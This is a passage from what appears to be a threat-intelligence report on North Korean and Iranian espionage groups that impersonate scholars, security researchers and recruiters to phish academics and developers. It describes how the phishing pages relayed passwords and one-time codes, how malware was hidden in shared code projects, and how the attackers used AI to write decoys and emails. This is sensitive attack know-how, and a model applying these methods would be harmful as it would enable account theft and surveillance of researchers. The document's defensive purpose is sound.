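The hackers used these servers to control infected computers, develop malware, manage stolen data and experiment with AI. Genians reported in August 2026 that the hackers had installed three programs for running language models on their own machines. Running a model locally lets spies avoid sending their questions to an outside company. The hackers had also collected speech-recognition software, components for building AI agents, and many Korean-language tutorials.

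The logs show that one operator typed a question in Korean about how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it into English with Google Translate, and pasted the result into ChatGPT. In another entry, the writer asks for some material to be searched for passwords and cryptocurrency details, requests a detailed analysis that isn't done carelessly, and says thank you. Genians suspects that this request was also meant for an AI model but found no record of anyone submitting it.

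The logs also helped with attribution. The operators used spellings that are normal in North Korea but not in the South, and kept them even when correcting their typing. One computer listed its manufacturer as Arirang, a name North Korea has used for tablets and phones. Genians didn't treat the name as conclusive, but together with the spellings and the similarities to Kimsuky's earlier malware, it makes a good case that Kimsuky was responsible.

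Genians found no sign that the group was training its own AI models. It judged that the hackers were still learning how to use existing models in their work. The tutorials support this, since experts would have little need for so many introductions.

Kimsuky's clearest practical use of AI so far is making decoys, the harmless documents that appear on the screen while malware installs itself. The group previously reused documents stolen in earlier attacks. Since early 2026 it has also regularly used AI-generated ones, on subjects such as cryptocurrency, investment and game development.

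The results have been uneven. In *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys*, Genians examined 13 malicious files from mid-August 2026 and 29 related decoys. It found only 11 different documents among the decoys, which the hackers had distributed repeatedly under random names. Four had the name of an AI coding tool in their file properties and the same creation time, down to the second. In places, the AI had inserted placeholders for missing figures, and the hackers sent the documents out without filling them in. Three of the 13 malicious files displayed only an error message because the hackers had left out the step that downloads the decoy.

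These decoys imitated insurance notices, interest payments and other business paperwork, whereas Kimsuky's earlier ones had mostly concerned diplomacy, security and academia. AI may have made it easier to cover new subjects, because someone who knows little about Korean insurance can now produce a passable notice in minutes. The approaches to researchers in 2026 still relied heavily on genuine material, such as a real conference or a professor's column, and an attacker who can copy a real conference programme has little need for AI to write one.

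In the samples that Genians analysed, the decoy document appears only after the victim has opened the malicious file. The email and the file name, not the decoy, must therefore have persuaded the victim to open it, although Genians argues that polished documents make people more likely to open malicious files. A convincing decoy may still stop the victim from realising afterwards that something is wrong.

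AI matters more for the emails themselves. In 2023 the agencies told readers to watch for awkward sentences, bad grammar and expressions used only in North Korea. Genians now warns that AI is quickly making such clues less useful. A hacker who makes North Korean spelling mistakes in private can use AI to send a target flawless English or South Korean-style Korean. Clumsy phrasing is still grounds for suspicion, but researchers can no longer trust an email just because it is well written.

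The rest of the attack has changed much less. Genians found that Kimsuky's ways of getting into a computer did not differ significantly from its established ones. The hackers still have to find a believable reason for writing, and the target still has to reply, sign in or open a file. Genians's evidence includes no success rates for either period, so we can't tell from it whether more people fall for the emails than before.

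AI could make a larger difference after a successful attack. A scholar's mailbox may hold tens of thousands of messages, many in a foreign language, and somebody in Pyongyang has to find the few that matter. Genians found that the hackers had set up one of their programs to answer questions using a collection of their own documents. It warned that the same method could quickly find valuable information in stolen files, and that speech recognition could do the same for stolen recordings of calls and meetings. The logs show that Kimsuky had prepared the tools, but not how much stolen material it searched with them.

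## Iranian operators posing as scholars

Charming Kitten, an espionage group with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, also poses as scholars when it writes to researchers. It mostly wants their email passwords, whereas Kimsuky sometimes seeks only their opinions. Charming Kitten chooses its targets individually and may spend weeks on one, so its campaigns are far smaller than the Mabna Institute's mass phishing of professors. Unlike Kimsuky, it has asked targets for phone and video calls, and its operators sometimes keep chatting with a target until the target signs in.

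### An invented conference at SOAS

In early 2021, the Iranian group Charming Kitten used a Gmail address to pose as a real fellow at the University of London's School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) and wrote to a target about an online conference on US security challenges in the Middle East. Proofpoint's *Operation SpoofedScholars*, published that July, describes the rest of the exchange.

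In the first email, the sender mentioned only a possible invitation. The sender wanted to discuss it by phone, but the target hedged and insisted on a written proposal, so the sender supplied some details. After a few more emails, the target received a full invitation to the non-existent conference. The sender then tried to set up a video call.

An offer to talk makes a stranger seem more genuine, because most people assume that an impostor would rather stick to writing. The operators' English was passable, and Proofpoint thought they were open to speaking by video, though it doesn't report any such call. Proofpoint suspected they wanted the targets' mobile numbers so they could send malware or more phishing messages to their phones.

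Once a target had agreed on a time to register, the operators sent a personal link. It led to a fake page on the real SOAS Radio website, which the group had hacked. The rest of the site worked as normal. To sign in on the fake page, visitors chose their email provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and a box opened for their password.

Many real websites let people sign in with a Google account, so the request may have looked ordinary. On those sites the visitor types the password on a page at Google's own address, but here it went to the attackers. A target who checked the web address would have seen that of a real site, with the right university's name in it. Proofpoint regarded the use of a real site as an advance on the group's earlier campaigns, which had used websites the group controlled from the start.

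The operators insisted that targets sign in while an operator was online. Proofpoint concluded that they planned to test each stolen password by hand immediately. An operator who is online can also ask the target for a texted code before it expires. Proofpoint doesn't describe this in the SOAS case, and at the time it recommended a second factor as extra protection against the group.

Some months later, the operators used a second SOAS scholar's name to ask for contributions to another conference. In mid-May they used the first scholar's name again, with a slightly different address, to recruit people for a webinar. They also began sending the registration link sooner, without the long conversation.

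Proofpoint saw the group approach fewer than ten organisations. The targets were senior think-tank staff, professors and journalists who covered the Middle East, and the group had gone after most of them before. At least one target also received a phishing email at a personal address, from a different persona. Proofpoint worked with the authorities to notify victims but did not say how many people had given up their passwords.

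SOAS said that the hackers had obtained no personal information and had not affected its internal data systems, according to IranWire. That covers the university's own data, but the people who typed passwords into the false page had accounts with Google, Microsoft and other providers, where SOAS could not see what happened next. SOAS also said that the radio site was not one of its official academic domains, and a spokesperson described it as one of the university's "peripheral systems", but the site was still useful to the attackers because its address contained the SOAS name.

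Proofpoint had high confidence that Charming Kitten supports the Guards' intelligence collection, but could not confirm that the group is part of the Guards. It attributed the SOAS campaign to the group because the methods and choice of targets matched earlier operations.

### Several colleagues in one thread

In June 2022 Charming Kitten began copying other supposed scholars and experts into its emails. It used real people's names but controlled all the addresses. Proofpoint's *Look What You Made Me Do*, from September 2022, describes three cases.

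In one case, a supposed research director at a US foreign policy institute sent questions about Israel, the Gulf states and the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements that established relations between Israel and several Arab countries. He copied in a supposed director at the Pew Research Center, who replied a day later to support the request. Neither email contained a link or file. Proofpoint says such questions usually precede something malicious, but that the group may also have been ordered to ask them. In that case, a full reply would itself have been useful to the group, as such replies are to Kimsuky.

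Another target was a genome researcher. A supposed scientist wrote about organ regeneration and copied in personas posing as a health specialist from the think tank Chatham House and the chief editor of *Nature Biotechnology*. When the researcher replied, the first persona sent a link to a malicious document. Medical researchers are unusual targets for Charming Kitten, although it also phished some in December 2020.

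The third case involved two academics at the same university, one prominent in nuclear arms control. The main persona wrote about a possible clash between the United States and Russia and copied in three other personas. One of the academics replied, then stopped responding. A little over a week later, the persona sent a link to the promised article and, in a separate message, a password, saying it kept the document secure. Four days after that, one of the copied-in personas took over, apologised and sent the same link and password again.

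The group was exploiting what psychologists call social proof, or informational social influence. People who are unsure what to do tend to copy others, as Computer Weekly explains in its report on the technique. This is often sensible. If two acquaintances independently recommend a conference, the second recommendation is further evidence that the conference is real, because they are unlikely to have made up the same event. In Charming Kitten's emails, the second opinion adds no evidence because the same operators are behind both.

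Copying in a second persona can make an email more convincing even if that persona never writes. The recipient expects the editor of a famous journal to object if a stranger falsely claims to be working with him, so his silence looks like agreement, but the real editor never saw the email. Additional personas also make it easier to chase a target who has stopped replying. An apology from the sender's supposed colleague gives the target a new person to answer and may seem less pushy than a second reminder from the same stranger.

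Recorded Future (2022), a security company, studied Iranian operators' approaches more broadly and found that the operators appear to use many of the "principles of influence" from research on persuasion. It's harder to say how much the extra personas help, because Proofpoint gives no success rates with and without them. In the nuclear case, three additional names did not stop the target from losing interest. Extra personas also add risk for the operators, because an alert target may expose several at once.

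The copied-in addresses are a weakness of the method. Proofpoint's warning signs include personal email accounts for the sender and others in the conversation. A real researcher may sometimes write from Gmail, but it would be odd for colleagues at three institutions to do so in the same thread.

### A WhatsApp invitation to Human Rights Watch

In October 2022, a Human Rights Watch employee who worked on the Middle East and North Africa received a conference invitation on WhatsApp, supposedly from a think tank in Lebanon. The sender used the same format as the think tank's earlier invitations and posed as someone who had once worked there. Because that person had left, a call to the think tank would probably have shown that the invitation was fake.

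The employee found the messages suspicious and passed them to the organisation's information security team without clicking the link. The team confirmed that the messages were phishing. The link would have led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page.

The attackers had sent each target a link ending in five random letters and digits. That allows about 60 million combinations (Human Rights Watch says 6 million, apparently by mistake), few enough for a computer to try them all. The team did so and found 44 working links. Many led to phishing pages showing the intended victim's email address. With Amnesty International's Security Lab, the team identified 18 more targets, including activists, journalists, academics, diplomats and politicians. Fifteen responded and confirmed receiving the same WhatsApp messages between mid-September and late November. The attackers also targeted a second Human Rights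 Watch employee.

Most of what we know about this campaign therefore came to light because one employee reported a message. Reporting it also helped people who did not know that someone was reading their mail. At least three of the 20 targets had lost control of their accounts: a correspondent for a major US newspaper, a women's rights defender in the Gulf, and Nicholas Noe, a consultant for Refugees International in Lebanon.

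That is a success rate of at least 15 per cent, nearly double the Mabna hackers' 8 per cent. But with only 20 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent, so this doesn't show that personal invitations work better than mass emails. Three of the targets never responded to the investigators, and some of them may also have lost their accounts.

The attackers kept messaging targets on WhatsApp while the targets clicked through the fake pages. Targets entered their password on one page and their authentication code on a second, and the attackers used both to log in to the account. The method worked against codes sent by text or generated by an app, but not against a hardware security key.

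Once inside, the attackers could read the victims' emails, cloud files, calendars and contacts. They copied several mailboxes to an outside Microsoft service. Human Rights Watch believed nobody had reported the group doing this before. In at least one case they also used Google's export service, which archives almost everything an account holds, including web searches, payments and travel. The record of travel and locations could be more dangerous than the emails for a researcher who meets dissidents.

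The attackers entered the accounts almost immediately and stayed for about five days, until the investigators told the victims and helped remove the attackers' device. None of the victims had noticed. Google recorded the activity on a security page, but at the time it didn't put a lasting notice in the inbox or send an alert to the Gmail app.

Human Rights Watch attributed the campaign to Charming Kitten with high confidence. The phishing page's code closely resembled code from two other campaigns, one in August 2021 that Google linked to Iranian state hackers and one in November 2022 that Recorded Future linked to Charming Kitten. The attackers normally hid behind a commercial VPN, but someone connected to one victim's inbox from an IP address in Tehran, perhaps after forgetting to switch the VPN on.

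### Israeli computer scientists and false video meetings

Hackers linked to Charming Kitten also impersonated other people to target prominent Israelis in 2022. The Algemeiner's *Iranian Hackers Said to Target Senior Israeli Military Officials, US Diplomat* (2022) reports that one posed as a former US ambassador to Israel and approached the chair of a leading Israeli security think tank. Another, posing as a former military official, wrote to former foreign minister Tzipi Livni and repeatedly asked her to open a document using her email password. The requests made her suspicious, and she contacted the official.

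In these cases the attackers relied on famous names and on people who might already know each other. Three years later, they used unfamiliar personas to target computing academics. Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) describes this campaign, which began in mid-June 2025, shortly after war broke out between Israel and Iran.

Iranian operators used invented identities to contact leading computer scientists and security experts at Israeli universities, claiming to work for cybersecurity companies. Some posed as assistants to technology executives or researchers, and one posed as a cyber threat analyst. The operators also approached Israeli journalists.

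These academics resemble AI researchers much more closely than the Middle East specialists do. A security company seeking a professor's advice is a believable pretext in almost any technical field, whereas a conference on Gulf security is of little use for approaching someone who studies computer networks. A war also gives the company a reason to hurry. Because the employee is invented, there is no real person who might hear about the impersonation and warn people, although the company could still confirm that nobody of that name worked there.

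Some of the approaches came by email. Check Point Research thought the attackers had used AI to write at least one of these emails, because it was formal, well organised and free of grammatical errors. That is rather thin evidence, since a careful person can write such an email too. The attackers spelled the sender's name "Sarah Novominski" in the email but "Sara Noviminski" on the account, and some targets noticed the mistake.

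Other approaches came through WhatsApp, which a university's email filters can't inspect. One message cited the tensions with Iran to press for an urgent meeting and suggested meeting in person in Tel Aviv. Check Point Research suspected that the offer was meant to get the target to agree quickly to an online meeting, but given Iran's record, the company could not entirely rule out a physical threat. Offering to meet in person makes an impostor seem genuine, as did the supposed SOAS fellow's request to talk by video.

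The first messages contained no links. The attackers replied promptly to anyone who answered and steered the conversation towards an online meeting. They also asked for the target's email address, as someone would before sending a calendar invitation. They then filled in that address on the fake sign-in page, as Google often does for returning users.

Some targets received a link to what looked like a Google Meet page. The attackers had built it with Google's free website service, so the link led to a genuine Google address. The page was only a picture of a meeting invitation, and clicking anywhere on it took the visitor to the attackers' own site, which imitated Google's sign-in page. Anyone who had verified the first address might not have checked the second. Charming Kitten had gained the same advantage in 2021 by breaking into the SOAS Radio site, but using Google's service made a break-in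 unnecessary.

The fake sign-in page could imitate nearly every step that Google might require. Depending on how the victim had secured the account, this could mean entering a code from a text, email or authenticator app, or approving a prompt on the phone. The page kept a live connection to the attackers' server, so they could choose which page the victim saw next.

Unlike in the relay described earlier, the victim saw only copies of Google's pages. But the attackers could enter the victim's password on the real Google site, see which second factor it required, and show the victim a matching request. When the victim typed in a texted code, a person or program could use it on the real site before it expired.

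The page also recorded each keystroke, so victims who typed a password but had doubts and closed the page without submitting it had still given it away. They might well believe the password was safe and not change it.

Several targets escaped the attack. One, writing in Hebrew, refused to use the link because it asked for a password. Another tried to switch to a legitimate meeting link, but the attackers insisted on theirs. A real analyst would hardly care whose link they used, so proposing a different one is an easy test that is likely to expose a fake meeting.

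It isn't clear how many others the attackers fooled. Check Point Research found more than 130 web domains connected with the operation since January 2025. Sergey Shykevich, one of its researchers, told Lyons of The Register that the attackers used one or two for each person, which suggested dozens of intended targets. An estimate of more than 65 people, based on the number of domains alone, could be too high because some domains only served the attackers' own systems and the total covers months before the academics heard from anyone. Briefly's *WhatsApp chat from infosec expert could be Iranian phish* quotes Shykevich as saying that the company had "no visibility" into how many became victims.

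Check Point Research attributed the campaign to Charming Kitten, and some of the older servers matched a set that security researchers had already linked to part of the group. Check Point does not say why the attackers wanted access to the professors' mailboxes. They may have been looking for information about Israeli cyber defence, or for accounts they could use to approach better-placed people.

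The publicity did not stop the operation. In autumn 2025 the French security company Stormshield searched for pages with the same code and found two more servers. One had 49 domains, most with names that suggested video meetings. The attackers had registered the newest on 20 September. The sites were easy to find because the attackers had not changed how they set them up. Most of the related links submitted to a public malware-checking service came from Israel, so Stormshield thought Israelis were probably still the targets.

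### Think-tank experts with misspelt names

Also in June 2025, someone posing as Suzanne Maloney, an Iran expert who directs the foreign policy programme at the Brookings Institution, wrote to more than 20 people at another US think tank. The sender misspelt Maloney's first name in both the email and the Gmail address. Proofpoint's *Crossed wires* describes this and several later approaches.

The recipients worked on subjects including defence, economic security, global health and advanced technology, but all received the same proposal to collaborate on social change in Iran. A semiconductor specialist might have wondered why Maloney wanted their help. Writing to so many colleagues at once also increases the chance that two of them will discuss the message.

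When one target answered, the persona insisted on confirming the target's identity before continuing. This may have been a real precaution by the attackers, but it also required the target to prove who they were, when the sender was the one who needed checking. The persona then proposed a meeting and gave the time in Israel's time zone, although the target was in the United States.

The attackers then sent a link that seemed to lead to documents for the meeting but opened a fake Microsoft sign-in page. When the target voiced suspicion, the attackers removed the password step and switched from credential phishing to a malicious download. The link now led to another imitation site with several files, one of which installed a legitimate program for controlling computers remotely.

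Later in June, a second false Maloney, with her name spelt correctly, asked an academic to help investigate the Revolutionary Guards. A week later, the same academic received the same text from a false Patrick Clawson, a director at the Washington Institute, another think tank. The false Clawson wrote again in August about Iran's activities in Latin America. The email addresses in his signature were different from the one he was using.

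Proofpoint thought the hackers were Iranian but could not match them to a known group. Their opening emails resembled Charming Kitten's, while their websites and use of remote-control software resembled those of two other Iranian groups. Proofpoint suggested several possible explanations, including shared suppliers, staff who had changed teams, and more than one contractor working on the same task.

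In February 2026, Charming Kitten wrote to the personal account of someone at a US think tank. It posed as the head of research at the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, and proposed a roundtable on air defence in the Middle East. Proofpoint's *Iran conflict drives heightened espionage activity against Middle East targets* (2026) reports that the sender first shared a harmless document describing the event. The target could therefore open a file from the sender and find nothing wrong.

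The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the Iranian government shut down the country's internet. The conversation continued, now with other targets at their work addresses. On 8 March the operators sent a link to a second document, which led to a fake sign-in page with the target's address already filled in. Proofpoint had seen no other campaign by a known Iranian group since the war began. The hackers kept up their slow attempt to get into one think tank's email while their country was under attack, which suggests that they took the work seriously.

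### From the work computer to the personal one

On 15 September 2026, British, American and Dutch agencies warned about malware that Iranian state hackers had used against people in all three countries since at least 2025. The UK NCSC's *Iranian Cyber Targeting of Dissidents, Activists and Journalists* (2026) documents a tactic that could be used just as easily against researchers, though it does not list them among the targets.

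The hackers study a target before making contact on a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Telegram. They often pose as someone the target already knows or as the service's technical support. Once they have built some trust, they send a file disguised to suit the conversation. Some of these files looked like programs, including an antivirus product and a password manager, and others looked like MRI results. The file displays what the target expects to see while it installs malware.

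The hackers often start with the target's work computer. If the file doesn't run there, or if they think the employer is likely to detect it, they ask the target to open it on a personal device instead. An employer may block unknown programs and record activity on its own computers, but it usually has no control over a laptop at home. The target bypasses these protections by switching devices, probably thinking the office computer has a routine fault.

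Academics may be especially likely to agree to such a request, because many already read drafts and join calls on their own machines. If a work computer won't open a file, that is a warning sign, and so is a sender's suggestion to try another device. The agencies advise organisations to help staff check their personal devices too.

Once installed, the malware can copy emails and messages, take screenshots, switch on the microphone and wipe the computer. It has appeared only on Windows machines. NCSC warns that the stolen information could allow Iran to track people's movements, and that some victims' personal details have appeared on pro-Iranian leak sites. Iranian intelligence services have in some cases plotted to kidnap or kill people abroad whom they regard as enemies. Britain's domestic intelligence chief said in October 2025 that his service had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal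 Iran-backed plots in a year, according to Martin (2026), in *Iranian cyber spies used fake MRI scan results*. The hacking may therefore put Iranian exiles who study the country's politics in physical danger.

The hackers in this case may not belong to Charming Kitten. NCSC attributes the activity to Iranian state actors without naming an agency. Martin points out that the methods closely match those in a March 2026 warning in which the FBI blamed Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, which is separate from the Revolutionary Guards. Security on Screen's *UK via NCSC and US issue alert over cyber actors* reports that in September 2024 UK and US agencies linked phishing of think-tank staff and journalists to the Guards. At least two parts of the Iranian state seem to use friendly conversation to reach people who write about Iran.

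### The office behind the personas

In October 2025, someone anonymously posted internal files from an Iranian hacking unit on GitHub. In *Charming Kitten exposed*, Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, identifies the unit as Department 40 of the Revolutionary Guards' intelligence organisation. About 60 people worked for the unit, formally employed by three front companies, and many had recruited relatives.

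The security company CloudSEK judged with high confidence that the files were genuine. The dates followed the Iranian calendar, the Bitcoin payments appeared in public records, some of the malware matched samples another company analysed in 2023, and passwords in the files worked on live servers. CloudSEK cautioned that parts of the material remain unverified.

According to DomainTools' *APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns* (2025), the files show that operators reported each month on their hours, completed tasks and phishing success rates. Supervisors signed the reports and compiled tables of emails sent, passwords captured and time spent inside each mailbox. One team handled phishing, and other staff monitored the stolen mailboxes. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* describes one employee drafting a request to rent a server, another recording the cost in euros and a supervisor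 approving it.

DomainTools argues that these measurements pushed operators to send more messages faster, even if that meant less secrecy. This pressure might help explain mistakes like the two spellings of Sarah Novominski's name, though the discrepancy could also be an ordinary typo.

Some of the files name individual researchers. Iran International reports that the department compiled profiles of foreigners and dual nationals and tried to get into some of their email accounts. Those profiled or targeted included Olli Heinonen, a former senior official at the International Atomic Energy Agency who had worked on Iran, and Giacomo Luciani, who studies the economics of energy in the Gulf. It is unclear whether any attempts succeeded, and the broadcaster found no sign that the department intended to harm the people named.

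In one internal report, written after a successful break-in, a hacker who had gone through a foreigner's inbox told senior officials how many of the emails involved Iranians or dual nationals and how those people could become new targets. A break-in may therefore endanger a victim's correspondents in Iran even if the victim has nothing to hide. The FBI advisory described Kimsuky using stolen mailboxes in a similar way, but this account comes from the hackers themselves.

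The files are weaker evidence about the approaches to professors. Most of the victims DomainTools describes are government bodies and companies in countries such as Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, and the hackers often got in through flaws in mail servers, without deceiving anyone. DomainTools also treats Charming Kitten as one organisation with several names, whereas the security company Mandiant distinguishes two groups within the Guards, APT35 and APT42. If Mandiant is right, the files may mainly describe close colleagues of the people who wrote to the Israeli academics.

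The most serious allegation is that the department helped gather information for a failed plot to kill Israelis in Istanbul in 2022. Iran International reports this, citing an unnamed source. The files list gathering intelligence for assassinations among the department's duties but don't mention the plot. Iran has denied any role, and its foreign ministry spokesman at the time called Israel's accusation "ridiculous".

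Iran has also rejected US accusations of hacking. In September 2022 its foreign ministry condemned what it called false accusations after the United States charged three Iranians with extorting hundreds of victims, The Times of Israel reported. In August 2024, US agencies said Iranians had used deception to try to reach people close to both presidential campaigns. Iran's mission to the United Nations called the claim unsubstantiated and challenged Washington to produce its evidence, according to DW's *US intelligence officials blame Iran for Trump, Harris hacks*.

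Proofpoint, Human Rights Watch and Check Point Research record no Iranian response to the campaigns against scholars that they describe. The closest is an older denial in Financial Tribune's *Cyber Attacks on US Denied*. Responding to a press report that also named journalists and academics as targets, a spokesman at Iran's UN mission said the accusation that Iran had hacked US officials was false.

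## Fake security researchers who offered to collaborate

In January 2021, Google reported that North Korean hackers had spent months posing as security researchers to break into the computers of real ones. They offered to research software flaws with their targets, whereas Kimsuky's personas ask policy experts for interviews and papers. The targets knew far more about hacking than most professors do, but some still ran the hackers' code.

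The targets worked in vulnerability research, the search for software flaws that an attacker could use. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw, to prove the danger is real. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which work even against people who install every update because the software's maker hasn't fixed them yet. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2021), warned that the hackers were trying to steal exploits and zero-days. Microsoft also thought they were probably after security research. A stolen zero-day would save the hackers the work of finding one, and they could use it against anyone with the same software.

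### Building a reputation

*New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) was the first report on the campaign from the Google team that tracks government-backed hackers. It describes how the hackers set up a research blog and several Twitter accounts, which they used to link to the blog, post videos of exploits and share one another's posts.

Microsoft traced the effort to mid-2020, when the hackers began sharing good security posts on Twitter. Their accounts eventually had about 2,000 followers, including many prominent researchers, and their posts usually got several hundred likes or shares. Anyone who looked up one of these personas would have found months of relevant activity and perhaps followers they recognized.

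The blog contained real analysis, mostly of flaws that other people had already made public, which let the hackers show some skill without revealing secrets of their own. It also had guest posts by genuine researchers who didn't know who ran it. Unlike the scholars whose names Charming Kitten used without their knowledge, these researchers had actually written for the impostors, so a suspicious reader who contacted one of them would have learned that the post was authentic.

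On 14 January 2021, the hackers shared a video that they said showed a working exploit for a recently fixed flaw in Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software. After several people commented on YouTube that the video was fake, the hackers used a second Twitter account to share the original post and insist that it was "not a fake video". Google later agreed with the commenters.

The commenters had spotted a real warning sign. But a faked exploit is more likely to come from a researcher exaggerating a result than from a foreign government, and the second account made it seem that people disagreed about whether the exploit was fake.

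### Two routes to infection

Some researchers received the malware in a shared project. The hackers started with harmless conversations about security on Twitter or LinkedIn. If the researcher was responsive, the hackers suggested moving to email or another messaging service. They then proposed working on a security flaw together and sent a folder of code. It contained the promised source code for an exploit, along with a hidden malicious file. The malware ran when the researcher built the source code into a working program.

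Building a colleague's code is a normal first step in checking it. A researcher could have read the exploit line by line and found nothing wrong, because the instruction that started the malware was in the project's settings.

Other researchers only visited the blog. On 14 October 2020, the hackers tweeted a link to a post about a new way to attack part of Google's Chrome browser. Some people who followed the link in Chrome between 19 and 21 October had malware on their computers soon afterwards. The hackers hadn't written to these people or sent them any files, according to Microsoft.

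Weidemann reported that the victims were using fully patched versions of Windows 10 and Chrome, and that Google couldn't confirm how the malware had got in. Microsoft suspected, but couldn't prove, that the blog had exploited Chrome flaws that had no fix yet or whose fix hadn't reached users. Two months later, Google's *Update on campaign targeting security researchers* said that other researchers had caught the same hackers using a zero-day in Internet Explorer, but that doesn't explain the infections through Chrome.

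Nobody has published a count of the victims. Condon and Rudis (2021), in *State-Sponsored Threat Actors Target Security Researchers*, wrote only that their company, Rapid7, knew of many researchers the hackers had targeted. The blog post also appeared on a Reddit forum for security specialists with 399,000 members, according to PortSwigger's *Industry rocked by APT-linked attacks leveraging zero-day browser and OS vulnerabilities*, but most members probably never saw it. Microsoft believed that the blog did not infect every visitor, even on the worst days.

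Microsoft discovered the campaign when its security software caught an attack in progress. It saw the hackers list every file on infected computers, take screenshots and install more malware. They also had a program for stealing passwords saved in Chrome. They once tried to exploit an old flaw to gain deeper control of a computer, but their code had a bug and crashed the machine.

Microsoft attributed the campaign with high confidence to a North Korean state group that it now calls Diamond Sleet and tracks separately from Kimsuky. It cited the group's methods, servers, malware and accounts. Google also blamed hackers backed by the North Korean government. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Google gave no further detail on how it knew. The attribution seems solid, since two companies with their own data reached the same conclusion.

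### What the targets noticed

A persona called James Willy asked Alejandro Caceres, who owned the security company Hyperion Gray, for help with a supposed zero-day. Caceres worked out what caused the flaw and sent back a written analysis. He realised only afterwards that the project contained malware. "Yes I was hacked," he wrote in a post that PortSwigger quotes.

Caceres had opened the project in a virtual machine, a simulated computer largely sealed off from the real one, and he said no customer information had leaked. But the hackers already had his analysis, which they had obtained by asking for it, much as Kimsuky does when it commissions a paper.

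A friend's recommendation also helped the hackers. The Stack reports that Caceres was frustrated that "someone vetted by a friend" could do this, and that he offered $20,000 to anyone who could identify the person responsible. The friend had presumably fallen for the same persona.

Another target, Richard Johnson, said the flaw he received was real and difficult to trigger. He too had run the code only in a virtual machine. On Twitter, the hackers asked a third target, who writes under the name BushidoToken, about research into zero-days in browsers and Windows. He guessed that they had picked him because he had commented on the Windows Defender flaw and used to have a zero-day hashtag in his profile.

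Of these three, only Caceres described finding the malware himself, and he found it late. Being experienced at attacking software doesn't make someone good at judging whether a stranger is who they claim to be. The targets were well qualified to judge the exploit code, but at least some of it was genuine, so understanding it may have made them trust the sender more. They also couldn't simply refuse code from strangers, because exchanging it is part of their job. The blog's readers typed no password and opened no attachment, so knowing about phishing wouldn't have helped them either.

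Caceres and Johnson limited the damage by habitually working in virtual machines, which offer some protection even when the user doesn't suspect the persona. Weidemann recommended going further and using separate machines, physical or virtual, for general browsing, talking to other researchers, opening other people's files and doing one's own research. That is a lot of trouble every day, and a researcher in a hurry may well skip it.

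These accounts probably make the campaign look less harmful than it was. People can more easily admit publicly to being hacked if the hackers reached only a virtual machine, and those who lost unpublished exploits had good reason to keep quiet.

Caceres also retaliated against North Korea. According to Phaup (2022), a man calling himself P4x told *WIRED* in 2022 that he had traced the attack on him to North Korea and reported it to the FBI and other authorities, who ignored him. In late January 2022, he began taking North Korea's public websites offline and kept them down on and off for more than a week. HITB's *A Vigilante Hacker Took Down North Korea's Internet*, a repost of a later *WIRED* article, identifies P4x as Caceres.

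### New personas in 2021 and 2023

The hackers started again less than two months after Google exposed them. On 17 March 2021 they launched a website for a fake security company in Turkey that supposedly sold exploits and tested clients' defences. They created new profiles for its staff and for two supposed recruiters at antivirus companies. One recruiter claimed to work for "Trend Macro", a name resembling that of the real company Trend Micro. Google found nothing malicious on the website at the time, so it may have caught the hackers while they were still building the company's reputation.

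In September 2023 Google reported another campaign, which it thought was probably by the same people because the methods were similar. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) describes one case in which the hackers discussed a possible collaboration with a researcher for months. They met the researcher on X, formerly Twitter, then moved to an encrypted messaging app and eventually sent a file that exploited a zero-day in a popular program. The program's maker released a fix on 12 September.

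The malware in the file checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, then sent the hackers information about the computer, including a screenshot. Such checks are common in malware because investigators use virtual machines. In this campaign, the hackers would also have learned from the check whether they had reached the researcher's real computer or only an isolated virtual machine. Virtual machines are still worth using, even though the hackers evidently expected them.

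The same hackers had published a free tool on GitHub in September 2022 and updated it several times. It downloaded technical files that researchers use to examine how programs work. It was apparently useful, but it could also fetch and run any code the hackers chose. Google advised anyone who had used it to make sure their computer was clean, which would probably mean reinstalling the operating system.

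Researchers could find the tool themselves, so the hackers didn't have to approach anyone. A year of updates made it look like an ordinary, maintained project. Google doesn't say how many people downloaded it or whether the hackers ever used the hidden function.

### Coding tests and job offers

Other North Korean hackers use shared code to attack software developers in general, mostly to steal cryptocurrency. They pose as recruiters on sites such as LinkedIn, offer well-paid jobs and give applicants a coding test that contains malware. Security companies call the longest-running of these campaigns Contagious Interview.

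In September 2026, Japanese, US, Australian and German agencies said this campaign had infected at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries. The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026) reports that the hackers took money or login details from over 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets. They stole $10.71 million, or roughly $360 per infected device. Both totals are minimums, but the low average suggests that most of the devices held little or nothing worth stealing. Some may be more useful for getting into an employer's network, and the agencies warned that the hackers could use them for espionage and to steal intellectual property.

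A job applicant has even less reason than a security researcher to refuse a stranger's code, since refusing may end their chance of getting the job. Applicants are also unlikely to ask their current employer's security team to check a test from a competitor. Hutchins's *Inside Lazarus* (2026) describes a group that mainly targets developers of cryptocurrency-related software. His company, Expel, judges with high confidence that the group is North Korean. According to Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack*, opening the project folder in a popular code editor starts the malware in some of the group's tests, so applicants may have no chance to inspect the code first. The code itself contains a second trap for applicants who use a different editor or open the folder in the first editor's safe mode.

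Some of these campaigns target people who work on AI. KnowBe4's *North Korean Hackers Target Job Seekers With Phony Interviews* (2026) quotes Recorded Future's finding that one group had targeted developers in AI, cryptocurrency, finance and several other fields, in regions including Europe and South Asia. The security company Validin found a fake hiring platform, modelled on a real recruiting service, that targeted job seekers in AI and cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Fake job site aids North Korean hackers* reports that Validin's chief executive said candidates are more likely to run software they think comes from an interviewer. According to the news site Cyber Security News, the hackers presented the platform as an AI-powered interview tool.

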